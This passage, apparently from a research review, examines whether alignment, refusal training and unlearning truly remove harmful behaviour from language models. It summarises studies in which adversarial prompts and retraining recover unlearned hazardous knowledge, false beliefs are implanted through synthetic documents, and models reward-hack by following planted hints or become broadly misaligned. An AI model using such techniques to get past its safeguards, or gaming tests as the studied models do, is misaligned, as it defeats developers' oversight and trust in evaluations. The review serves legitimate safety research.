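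Their reply about the third premise is stronger. The difference between the parts can shrink as the prompt grows, but not too fast. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of the prompt's length, the 2.4 sentences in the earlier example become about 5.6, and squaring α raises this to about 19 instead of 4.4. Making the bad part rarer is then more useful. But if the difference starts at 10 and halves with every sentence, the total cannot exceed 20. The example requires 23.7, so the theorem no longer guarantees that any prompt will work.

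*Mission Impossible* (2024) proves a statistical bound which implies that a pretrained model that has learned its training text well will, on average, reproduce the harmful behaviour in that text when asked directly. This supports the first premise, that α is above zero, but does not establish the second, because a model that behaves this way on direct requests could still behave well after many other prompts.

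### A test of the mixture view

If a language model is a mixture, its behaviour should change predictably as the prompt gets longer. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this change from Bayes' rule. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without further training. The formula has separate terms for how much weight the model gives a task at the start, how well it knows the task and how quickly it learns from the prompt. Researchers can therefore fit the formula to a model before and after fine-tuning to see which of these has changed.

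They compared it with three formulas that do not assume a mixture. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average true value, so lower is better. For the toy models, they fitted each formula to the first 5 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest.

| Formula | Toy models, prediction | Seven real models, fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
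| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian formula predicted the toy models best, but those models had learned from artificial text that was a mixture of five sources. On real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, most of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that language models behave in a way compatible with the mixture view, but say they have not proved it.

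A small amount of fine-tuning to imitate only one of the five sources mainly changed the toy models' starting weights and left their knowledge of the other sources intact. DPO changed more of the models' knowledge, including knowledge of the source it was meant to favour, as in the displacement described earlier.

They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version gave unsafe behaviour a lower weight at the start, but the weight still rose to its maximum with long enough prompts. This supports the half of Wolf and colleagues' conjecture about α. It gives less support to the half about β, because the tuned model was generally better at in-context learning but not on HarmBench, the safety benchmark. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may leave knowledge intact because it uses so little computing power compared with pretraining. If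 so, the result may not hold for newer models, whose developers use much more computing power for fine-tuning.

### Finding the prompt

A proof that a prompt exists does not provide a practical way to find it. Four 20-token sentences from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about 10^376 combinations, so trying them all is impossible.

Wolf and colleagues reply that the prompts in their theorem are not isolated cases. With a further assumption about how much the evidence varies between texts, they prove that most sufficiently long texts of a certain kind have the same effect. In the earlier example, a 90 per cent success rate would require about 5 sentences at the low end of their estimates of this variation and 40 at the high end. They acknowledge that the proof relies on access to the bad part, which nobody has in practice. Their stand-ins for it were good enough to find working prompts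 for Llama 2, but they had the model's parameters, so the experiment does not show how hard the search would be for someone who can only send prompts to a company's system.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that if one adversarial prompt exists, there are infinitely many, because any such prompt can be lengthened and still work. This assumes that models accept prompts of any length and that the added text makes no difference. Even then, the number of prompts is a poor measure of safety, since a single improvement to the model could block all the variants at once.

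The theorem also covers prompts that supply the output, which Greenblatt and colleagues ruled out in their definition of a capability. If a model says Sydney is the capital of Australia because a user asked it to repeat that sentence, it has not shown any tendency to assert the falsehood.

### A version without the mixture

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves a similar result without assuming that the model has a bad part. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. The paper shows that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are surjective for almost all settings of their parameters, so any kind of training is very unlikely to produce one that isn't.

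A layer can produce any output mainly because it adds a correction to its input, and normalisation keeps that correction within fixed limits. Suppose a layer takes one number as input and adds a continuous correction between −1 and 1. An input of 4 gives an output of at most 5, and an input of 6 gives an output of at least 5. The output changes without jumps as the input increases from 4 to 6, so some input in that range must give exactly 5. Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to extend this argument to long lists of numbers, and then apply it layer by layer.

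The result assumes that someone can freely choose the numbers that enter the network. Someone typing a prompt can choose only tokens, and each token has a fixed list of numbers, so the input that produces a given output may not correspond to any text. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore say that their theorems do not directly apply to prompts for models that generate one token at a time. They also point out that such an input may exist but be infeasible to find.

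They also made GPT-2, a model from 2019, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article by choosing the numbers freely. GPT-2 could not have learned that sentence in training. Someone with this much control over a model can obtain text that was never in it, so recovering an output this way does not show that fine-tuning failed to remove it.

### Checks outside the model

Wolf and colleagues' theorem covers best-of-n selection, which must always show one of the model's replies, even if all of them are bad. It does not cover output filters, which can withhold every reply. Even if a prompt brought out the bad part completely, a filter that caught 95 per cent of bad replies would let only 5 per cent of them reach users. Applying the theorem to the model and filter together would require showing that the filtered output also contains a part that behaves badly after every prompt.

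Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control the model while it runs, such as altering its activations. The theorem can still apply to these methods, because a model with altered activations still has an output distribution. They avoid the theorem's conclusion only if they make one of its premises false.

A later paper, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), studies training that changes the probabilities of outputs without reducing any to zero, combined with filters that have limited computing power. It argues that this combination may not eliminate every harmful output that the original model could produce. It compares the combination with an ideal system that gives harmful outputs zero probability, which is a much stricter standard than removal under a stated test.

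Besides their proof about fast filters, which used time-lock puzzles, Ball and colleagues prove limits for slower, more powerful prompt filters. These results need a weaker cryptographic assumption, but they apply to a model that cooperates with a malicious user to get harmful requests past the filter. Ball and colleagues accept that such situations may be uncommon today.

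## Whether suppressed knowledge returns under adversarial prompts

Researchers need experiments to learn whether anyone can find the prompts that Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes. Unlearning provides the clearest tests because researchers choose which facts a model should forget and can compare what they recover with the original answers.

### How unlearning works

Gradient ascent, an early method, has no natural stopping point because it pushes down the unwanted answer's log-probability equally hard however unlikely the answer has become.

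Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes rarer. It multiplies each gradient-ascent step by

2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The multiplier starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.40 when the answer is a million times less likely than before, and to 0.02 when it is 10^20 times less likely. A 50-token answer reaches that second point once each token has become about 2.5 times less likely.

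Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the activations inside the network instead of on the answer's probability. For a chosen layer, training reduces

(distance between the activations on unwanted text and a random target)² + α × (change in the activations on other text)²

The first term scrambles what later layers receive when the topic comes up. The second protects everything else, and α sets how strongly.

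Newer methods vary these ideas. SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the starting model, and AltPO adds a reward for plausible alternative answers. ELM trains the model to avoid words it associates with expertise in the topic. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting step that would also affect a sample of material the model should retain.

### Facts about invented authors

The TOFU benchmark covers 200 invented authors, so a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark's own training data. In the standard versions, the model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them.

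Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all the authors and then compared six ways of making it forget some. Two of these change only the prompt and not the model's parameters: ICUL adds examples with wrong answers, and SPUL adds a set of trained numbers. "Forget quality" in the table measures how closely the model's behaviour on ordinary questions resembles that of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test, so 0.999 means the test found almost no difference between the two, not that 99.9 per cent of the knowledge has gone.

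| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Recovered by adversarial prompts, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | – |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | – |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

Adversarial prompts recovered nearly as much knowledge from the unlearned models as from the model that had not undergone unlearning. The researchers did not try these prompts on ICUL and SPUL, which had already failed on ordinary questions when there were more authors to forget.

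SimNPO had the best forget quality for two authors, but NPO leaked least in the table, which averages over eight kinds of adversarial prompt. This change in the ranking is not very reliable, because only 2.5 percentage points separate NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, and each figure comes from 320 replies and has a margin of error of about 5 points. If each model is instead judged by the kind of prompt that made it leak most, SimNPO leaked least, at 85 per cent, and RMU leaked most, at 95 per cent.

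The recovery rates depend on another model, the judge, which scored from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each reply revealed. Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery. One of them checked ten replies by hand, without seeing the scores, and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the three disagreements, the SimNPO model had said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. They were a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the reply 0.739.

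RMU's last place looks especially doubtful. The check included three of its replies. None clearly revealed the answer, but the judge had counted two as recoveries, with scores of 0.213 and 0.214. Three replies are too few to correct the 84.3 per cent, but they suggest that it includes some wrong or vague answers.

A model can also guess correctly. In the paper's main example of a recovery, the model gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might infer from his name. Guessing can't explain every case, though. One NPO model reproduced, word for word, a 27-word training answer about another author's style.

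In the leak@k experiments, a model that never saw the forgotten authors gave 62 per cent of the answers within 128 replies, so guessing could account for many recoveries here too. But Gupta and colleagues found that the correlations between their four models' leakage scores ranged from about zero to 0.29. This counts against guessing as the main explanation, because if most recoveries were easy guesses, the same questions should have leaked from all four models. Noise in the judge's scores would also weaken these correlations, however.

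Translating the questions recovered much less. Gupta and colleagues asked the models the questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (about 3 per cent) counted as leaks. The rate was 10 per cent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They measured leaks by how many words a reply shared with the correct answer, which can miss a correct answer that uses different words or another script.

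### Hazardous knowledge

Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, used the WMDP questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing gives an accuracy of about 25 per cent. They tested five unlearning methods on two models and recorded the highest accuracy from several adversarial searches. They also wrote 100 harmless questions on closely related topics in each field, to see what else the models had lost. The table gives accuracy in biology.

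| Method | Llama-3-8B: ordinary | Adversarial | Harmless | Zephyr-7B: ordinary | Adversarial | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 69.1% | – | 100% | 65.9% | – | 98% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% | 31.7% | 36.4% | 47% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% | 26.6% | 54.1% | 28% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% | 25.3% | 51.7% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% | 45.6% | 41.4% | 67% |
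| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% | 30.7% | 47.4% | 36% |

On Llama, RMU and SimNPO look almost equally effective at removing knowledge when tested with ordinary questions. Adversarial prompts raise the SimNPO model's accuracy to 60.1 per cent but barely change the RMU model's. On Zephyr, the ranking of methods nearly reverses under adversarial prompts. NPO and ELM seem to remove the most knowledge when tested with direct questions, but searches for adversarial prompts recovered more from those models than from models trained with any other method.

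Standard forgetting scores are a poor guide to how much can be recovered in free-text answers too. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) found in *REBEL* that NPO and SimNPO had similar forgetting scores on WMDP biology and on TOFU. Yet adversarial prompts recovered more from NPO on WMDP biology (60 against 33 per cent) and more from SimNPO on TOFU (60 against 36 per cent).

RMU resisted the searches best in Diamant and colleagues' experiments, but it also made the models worse at answering harmless questions. Llama's accuracy on harmless biology fell from 100 to 26 per cent, which is what guessing would give. After RMU training on cybersecurity, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60 to 23 per cent. A search can't recover much from a model that no longer answers multiple-choice questions properly. RMU worked better on Zephyr, which lost only about one percentage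 point on MMLU. The searches raised Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous questions by less than five points, but it still lost half of the harmless biology.

Gupta and colleagues found RMU the easiest method to defeat, and Diamant and colleagues found it the hardest. The two studies used different models, facts and settings, and they counted success differently. A vague free-text reply could pass Gupta and colleagues' judge, while a multiple-choice question requires the model to pick one particular letter.

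That requirement can make a model look more ignorant than it is. In Diamant and colleagues' results, the same accuracy, 24.67 per cent, recurs across different methods and prompts, as would happen if the models chose the same letter every time. Such a score shows that the model has stopped answering the questions, but it may still have the knowledge. Zephyr with ELM applied answered 28 per cent of the harmless biology questions correctly when asked directly and 93 per cent when the researchers changed the surrounding text, so it had kept most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

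The strongest searches for adversarial prompts usually needed access to the model's parameters. With that access, a search raised the accuracy of Llama treated with OrthoGrad to 62.5 per cent, while two searches that could only send prompts left it at about 25 per cent. The same method might therefore give more protection to a company that keeps its parameters private than to one that publishes them. But private parameters are not a reliable defence, because on Zephyr treated with ELM, a search that only sent prompts reached 54.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.3 per cent for a search that used the parameters.

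Diamant and colleagues dropped one adversarial test because its prompts gave away answers. One prompt mentioned that common whooping-cough vaccines do not contain a certain molecule, and the question asked which of four molecules the vaccines lack. The researchers could detect direct giveaways like this, but could not reliably detect hints, such as a remark about how bacteria change before a question on that subject. Rybak and colleagues' results carry a similar risk, because the program that writes their prompts is given the answer the prompts are meant to elicit. Giving the same prompts to a model that never had the knowledge would show whether they supply information.

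### Forgetting a person or thing

A model can know a person under several names and through many related facts, so blocking one answer leaves other ways to reach the rest. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, therefore target the way a model represents the whole subject. They take the average activations on prompts about the subject and subtract the average on prompts about other subjects:

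signature = mean activations for the subject − mean activations for others

This gives a direction in the network's activations. A temporary gate then shrinks the part of the activations along that direction, but only when that part is unusually large. It leaves the rest unchanged.

The gate would be easy to remove, so the researchers use it to produce training data. They pair each reply the model gives when the gate is on with its original factual reply, and train a small set of added parameters to prefer the gated reply. They also use unlikelihood penalties to lower the probability of the original facts and the subject's name. After training, they can remove the gate.

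On Llama-3.1-8B, adversarial prompts recovered the subject 63.9 per cent of the time before unlearning and 20.2 per cent afterwards. The rates after four other methods ranged from 54.4 per cent for OPT-OUT to 74.6 per cent for SimNPO, although nobody had tuned those methods to resist such prompts. When the prompts left out the subject's name, three measures of leakage fell by 73 to 77 per cent. Some kinds of prompt still recovered a good deal, and Mahmood and colleagues describe recovery as reduced rather than eliminated.

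They also tried to distinguish models that had weakened the subject internally from models that had only stopped naming it. They added up the probability of words linked to the subject over the first ten tokens of each reply, then divided the total by the original model's. The ratio was 0.05 for Llama 8B. It was 11 for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, even though only 3 per cent of that model's replies contained the name. For Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was 0.035 and 0.024.

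The Qwen 8B result shows that searching a model's replies for a name can miss most of what the model still reveals. But the ratio comes from output probabilities, so a low value is only indirect evidence about the knowledge stored in the model. Mahmood and colleagues do not claim to have deleted that knowledge irreversibly.

### Replacing one fact with another

Developers can also try to overwrite knowledge by training the model to produce something else in its place. In an early attempt in 2023, developers fine-tuned a model on text that replaced details from the Harry Potter books with alternatives. *Behemoth* (2026) reports that a 2024 audit found the model had kept much of the original knowledge.

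Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways to overwrite a true fact with a false one in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The simplest was to assert the false fact in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second was to directly edit the parameters that link a subject to a fact, such as changing the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. For the third, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the false fact was true. They then trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

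The 24 false facts varied in plausibility. Some, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science. Others were subtle technical errors or invented news dated shortly before or after the model's training data ended. The researchers checked whether the models used each fact in related tasks, then tried to get them to abandon it. They told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns.

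Instructions and synthetic documents both led the models to use most of the false facts in related tasks, but only the documents produced answers that the models usually kept when challenged. Models that had a fact only in their instructions often abandoned it. Direct editing did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact but not others. In tests on Qwen3-32B with six of the facts, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had no consistent effect on whether the model recovered the truth.

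The least plausible facts were fragile even after training on documents. A model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. In one reply about baking cakes, Qwen mentioned that 350°F was common advice and then recommended 450°F. Training changed which answer the models asserted, but they could still produce the old one.

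Correcting a model's mistake means replacing a falsehood with a truth, the opposite of implanting a falsehood. If plausible facts persist better when challenged, correction should be easier, because a true statement is usually consistent with the rest of what the model has learned. This is still a prediction, because the challenges tested only implanted falsehoods.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to look for traces of the overwriting in the activations. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the facts implanted by documents as true. A stricter probe, also trained on implanted facts, distinguished most of the false ones from true ones. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. The probe may have detected something other than disbelief, since the synthetic documents contained more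 words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

Training a model on documents for every fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each introduced by a short statement of the fact. They then gave it a statement of a new false fact in the same position. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on the new fact in 86 per cent of simple questions without saying where it had read it, up from 9 per cent before training. It abandoned the false fact more often when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact, but it was better at telling real people and places from invented ones, an ability that training on a single false fact tended to damage.

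Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to make the model mention its instructions less, rewarding it for acting on the fact without citing its source. The measured rate of belief rose, but they warn that this measure became harder to trust because they had trained against it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues more broadly that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is playing the part of a believer. The difference may not matter to a user who wants correct answers about cakes, but it does matter if the two models respond differently to a prompt that nobody tested.

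Jose and Stastny (2026) give an example of such a hidden difference in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as acceptable. The model expressed this view in answers to direct questions and in debates. The researchers then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems, which can make a model misbehave more widely. If the model had fully accepted that cheating was harmless, the wider misbehaviour should have been milder, but it was worse. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models rewarded for cheating without first being trained on the documents.

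The same method worked when the researchers used documents to create a new association between cheating and certain ethical views, rather than to break an old one. They suggest that the documents that presented cheating as acceptable may have strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour. If so, a model can pass every challenge to a new belief while the old association still affects how it learns.

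### Safety refusals and the accuracy of recovered answers

Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually leaves the knowledge in place, so a successful adversarial prompt can recover more than it could after unlearning. In Anthropic's tests of its first classifiers, adversarial prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a model with refusal training alone. The newest system had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, but it also has filters, and its tests used a stricter definition of a successful attack, so the result doesn't show how much refusal training has improved since then.

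A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading, because someone who finds a working adversarial prompt can reuse it. If it takes 198,000 attempts to find one that works half the time, the next hundred uses of it will yield about fifty answers. So the effort needed to find the first such prompt is more informative than the average over all attempts, unless the developer blocks the prompt. A search that finds nothing only sets a lower limit on that effort, and Anthropic's paid testers missed an attack that outside experts found.

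A reply that complies with a request may still be wrong. Diamant and colleagues' biology results make it possible to estimate how much accuracy comes back after unlearning:

share recovered = (accuracy under adversarial prompts − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

For Llama, the share is 84 per cent with OrthoGrad, 79 per cent with SimNPO, 62 per cent with NPO, 44 per cent with ELM and 7 per cent with RMU. Even the most successful search left the model less accurate than it was at the start. These figures may overstate the practical danger, because recognising the right option among four is easier than writing complete and correct instructions.

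Accuracy scores under adversarial prompts also don't separate two causes of lost accuracy. Unlearning may have destroyed some of the knowledge, or the adversarial prompt may have made the model perform worse in general. For example, attacks on Anthropic's filters lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. The filters had not changed the model's knowledge, so the attacks caused the drop.

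A tester can use harmless questions with known answers to separate errors caused by an adversarial prompt from errors caused by refusal training. The original model answers these questions freely, so the drop in its accuracy when the prompt is added measures the damage done by the prompt. If a model trained to refuse the same questions is equally accurate under that prompt, its refusal training has hidden the answers without making them less accurate.

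## Whether removal survives further training

Further training changes a model's parameters, so it can undo a suppression for every prompt at once, whereas an adversarial prompt changes only the model's input. In experiments described earlier, skills hidden behind a wrapper returned within a few training steps, and training on 30 examples restored much of the harmful ability that researchers had pruned away.

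This test matters most for open models, whose developers publish the parameters. Anyone can train a downloaded copy, and the developer can't recall it. Companies that keep their parameters private also continue to train their models, so a suppressed behaviour could return without anyone trying to bring it back. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on chosen topics, to make a model worse at hazardous biology. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly made this protection ineffective.

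### Relearning or learning for the first time

The main objection to retraining as a test is that it may teach the behaviour afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that measuring how quickly the knowledge returns doesn't show whether the model recovered it or learned it again, unless the tester also knows how quickly a model without the knowledge would learn it.

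They define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had learned the date would have slightly different parameters. Unlearning has removed the date if it would leave the same parameters in both cases, apart from chance variation in training. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the answer and the parameters after unlearning is then zero.

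To estimate how much information survives, Deeb and Roger used facts that don't help a model to guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B forget all of them, retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The retraining did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a high score had to come from knowledge that unlearning had left behind. They calculated

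recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent with each of the three unlearning methods tested, including RMU.

Experiments with invented birthdays show that the test can distinguish hidden facts from absent ones. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached only 31.2 per cent accuracy after retraining, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options. In another model, the researchers deliberately hid the birthdays by training them into the first half of the layers and unlearning them only in the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent after unlearning and rose to 83 per cent after retraining on other people's birthdays.

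When Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them across the whole network, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. Guessing would give at least 25 per cent, so little seems to have survived. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to erase. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which use fine-tuning to teach a model about invented authors, may make unlearning look more durable than it is for facts learned in pretraining.

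Retraining can also teach a model to pass the test without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, so they left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

Testing on separate facts doesn't work for skills, because a tester can't divide a skill such as writing code into independent pieces. The tester instead needs a model that never had the skill to compare against.

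### The same outputs from different parameters

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether removal survives further training under nearly ideal conditions. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero and their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. But when both models were trained on Korean again, the bilingual model learned it much faster. The result was the same for similar models trained to forget multiplication and division.

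The researchers also trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its parameters. Two models with almost the same output distribution can differ greatly in how easily an unwanted skill comes back.

Researchers call this kind of imitation "distillation". A real developer has no model that never learned the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues distilled an unlearned model into a fresh one. The fresh model kept the wanted skills and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than the unlearned model did. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model trained without the unwanted data. The result was weaker when the unlearning had gone badly. For example, RMU had left the arithmetic model with 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction,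 compared with 80 per cent for a method that makes the model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted answers.

Training a fresh model is expensive. A cheaper variant, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 and β = 1 the model has random parameters again. A higher α makes the model more resistant to relearning, but the model then needs more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent as much computing power.

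UNDO's results were weaker for hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model. It slowed relearning, but the model's average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88 per cent. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair stage, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

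### How PEARL trains recovery

Developers often want to stop a behaviour rather than delete knowledge. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to misbehave so that they could try to undo it. One kind cheated on multiple-choice questions by following hints in the prompt. If the prompt included a claim that an MIT researcher had chosen option E, for example, the model usually picked E even though it was wrong.

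The researchers compared several ways to suppress the cheating. In imitation training, the model learned from 1,000 hinted questions, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. In reward training, the model wrote four answers to each question and earned +1 for the right option and −1 for the planted one. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of answers that followed a hint, while ordinary training continued on questions without hints.

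PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) is the researchers' own variant of reward training. Once a model rarely cheats, it rarely begins an answer that leads to cheating, so it gets little practice at recovering from such a beginning. To provide that practice, the researchers collect answers from the cheating model, cut each one off at a random point and make the model in training continue from there. The reward depends only on the continuation, and training adjusts the probabilities of only those tokens.

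The method compares continuations from the same starting point:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If the model answers a question four times from the beginning and earns +1 each time, the rewards are equal, so training skips those answers. If it instead continues four times from a bad beginning, it might recover once for +1 and give the planted answer three times for −1. The average reward is then −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the recovery has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. Training then makes recovery more likely from a point the model would rarely have reached by itself.

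### A behaviour that vanished because the answers broke

The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B on 200 new questions, with and without hints. The exploitation rate is how often a model switches to the planted answer when it sees the hint, counting only questions it gets right without one. Each cell below gives accuracy without hints, accuracy with hints and the exploitation rate, in per cent.

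| Model | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5 / 43.0 / 26.1 | 53.8 / 42.9 / 19.8 |
| Trained to cheat | 45.5 / 14.0 / 70.3 | 46.8 / 9.7 / 71.9 |
| Imitation | 57.2 / 51.1 / 5.9 | 47.4 / 45.6 / 3.9 |
| Imitation from bad beginnings | 56.8 / 48.5 / 8.4 | 47.0 / 44.8 / 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8 / 31.8 / 44.7 | 39.5 / 0.7 / 0.6 |
| Reward training | 56.1 / 50.8 / 6.6 | 25.1 / 1.3 / 74.8 |
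| Imitation, then reward training | 56.0 / 48.6 / 7.2 | 40.8 / 41.6 / 1.3 |
| PEARL | 58.7 / 55.4 / 2.0 | 49.7 / 48.1 / 1.6 |

On Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent has the lowest exploitation rate in the table, 0.6 per cent, but the model also answered only 0.7 per cent of hinted questions correctly. It rarely followed hints because it rarely gave a usable answer when a hint was present. It still got 39.5 per cent right without hints, so a test of ordinary questions would have missed most of the damage. A likely reason is that none of the good answers in its training followed a hint. Training made the hinted answers less likely without showing the model what to write instead.

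Reward training alone failed on Qwen3-4B for a different reason. The cheating model followed hints so often that its four answers to a question usually earned the same reward, so there was little difference in reward to learn from. A short round of imitation training beforehand fixed this but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions, while PEARL worked without the imitation step.

Imitation training with the same kind of bad beginnings did slightly worse than plain imitation training on both models, so PEARL's advantage seems to depend on rewarding the model's own attempts to recover.

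### Teaching the cheating again

To test whether the suppression lasted, He and colleagues trained the suppressed models on more of the original bad examples. These are the exploitation rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | Before | After 500 examples | After 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Reward training | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

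PEARL lasted longest, but its rate still rose tenfold. About the same number of examples had raised the original model's rate from 26.1 to 70.3 per cent when the researchers first taught it to cheat. The suppressed models therefore seem to have resisted the training better than the original, although the two rounds may have used different settings.

On Qwen3-4B, the effect of plain imitation lasted longer than that of PEARL. After training on 500 bad examples, both models had exploitation rates of about 7.5 per cent, but after 2,000 the imitation model's rate was much lower than the PEARL model's. He et al. attribute this to how narrow the behaviour was. Every cheating answer depended on a recognisable hint, so the developers could write examples that dealt with it directly.

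Harmless training also brought some cheating back. After training on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints, GPT-OSS-20B's exploitation rate rose from 5.9 to 11.1 per cent with imitation, from 6.6 to 12.4 with reward training and from 2.0 to 4.1 with PEARL. All three rates roughly doubled, so PEARL finished lowest because it started lowest. But the same training cut the rate from 74.8 to 5.2 per cent in the Qwen3-4B model that reward training had failed to fix.

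### Broad misbehaviour and its control

The other kind of model had no recognisable trigger. He and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which caused the emergent misalignment described earlier. For example, when a user said they were bored, such a model might suggest taking expired medicines. A judge model classed 29.5 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned.

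Nobody could write examples aimed at a trigger, so the researchers used 500 general safety prompts with good replies. They then trained the models on insecure code again. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. Both reward methods began with a round of imitation.

| Model | Before | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
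| Imitation | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 14.1 |
| Reward training | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Although misalignment nearly quadrupled, its return is no evidence that the tendency survived imitation, because the original model (first row) became misaligned faster. The comparison isn't perfect, because the suppressed models had also received extra safety training. A fairer control would give the original model that training too.

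Part of PEARL's lead came from generating up to three times as many answers. In a comparison without the imitation stage, tripling the answers in ordinary reward training cut misalignment after 18,000 examples from 3.2 to 1.5 per cent, while PEARL's rate was 0.1 per cent. PEARL was also trained with the same judge that scored the results, but its rate was at most 1.4 per cent when scored by three other judges. PEARL had little effect on other abilities, with accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions at 53.3 per cent, compared with 55.2 for the original model.

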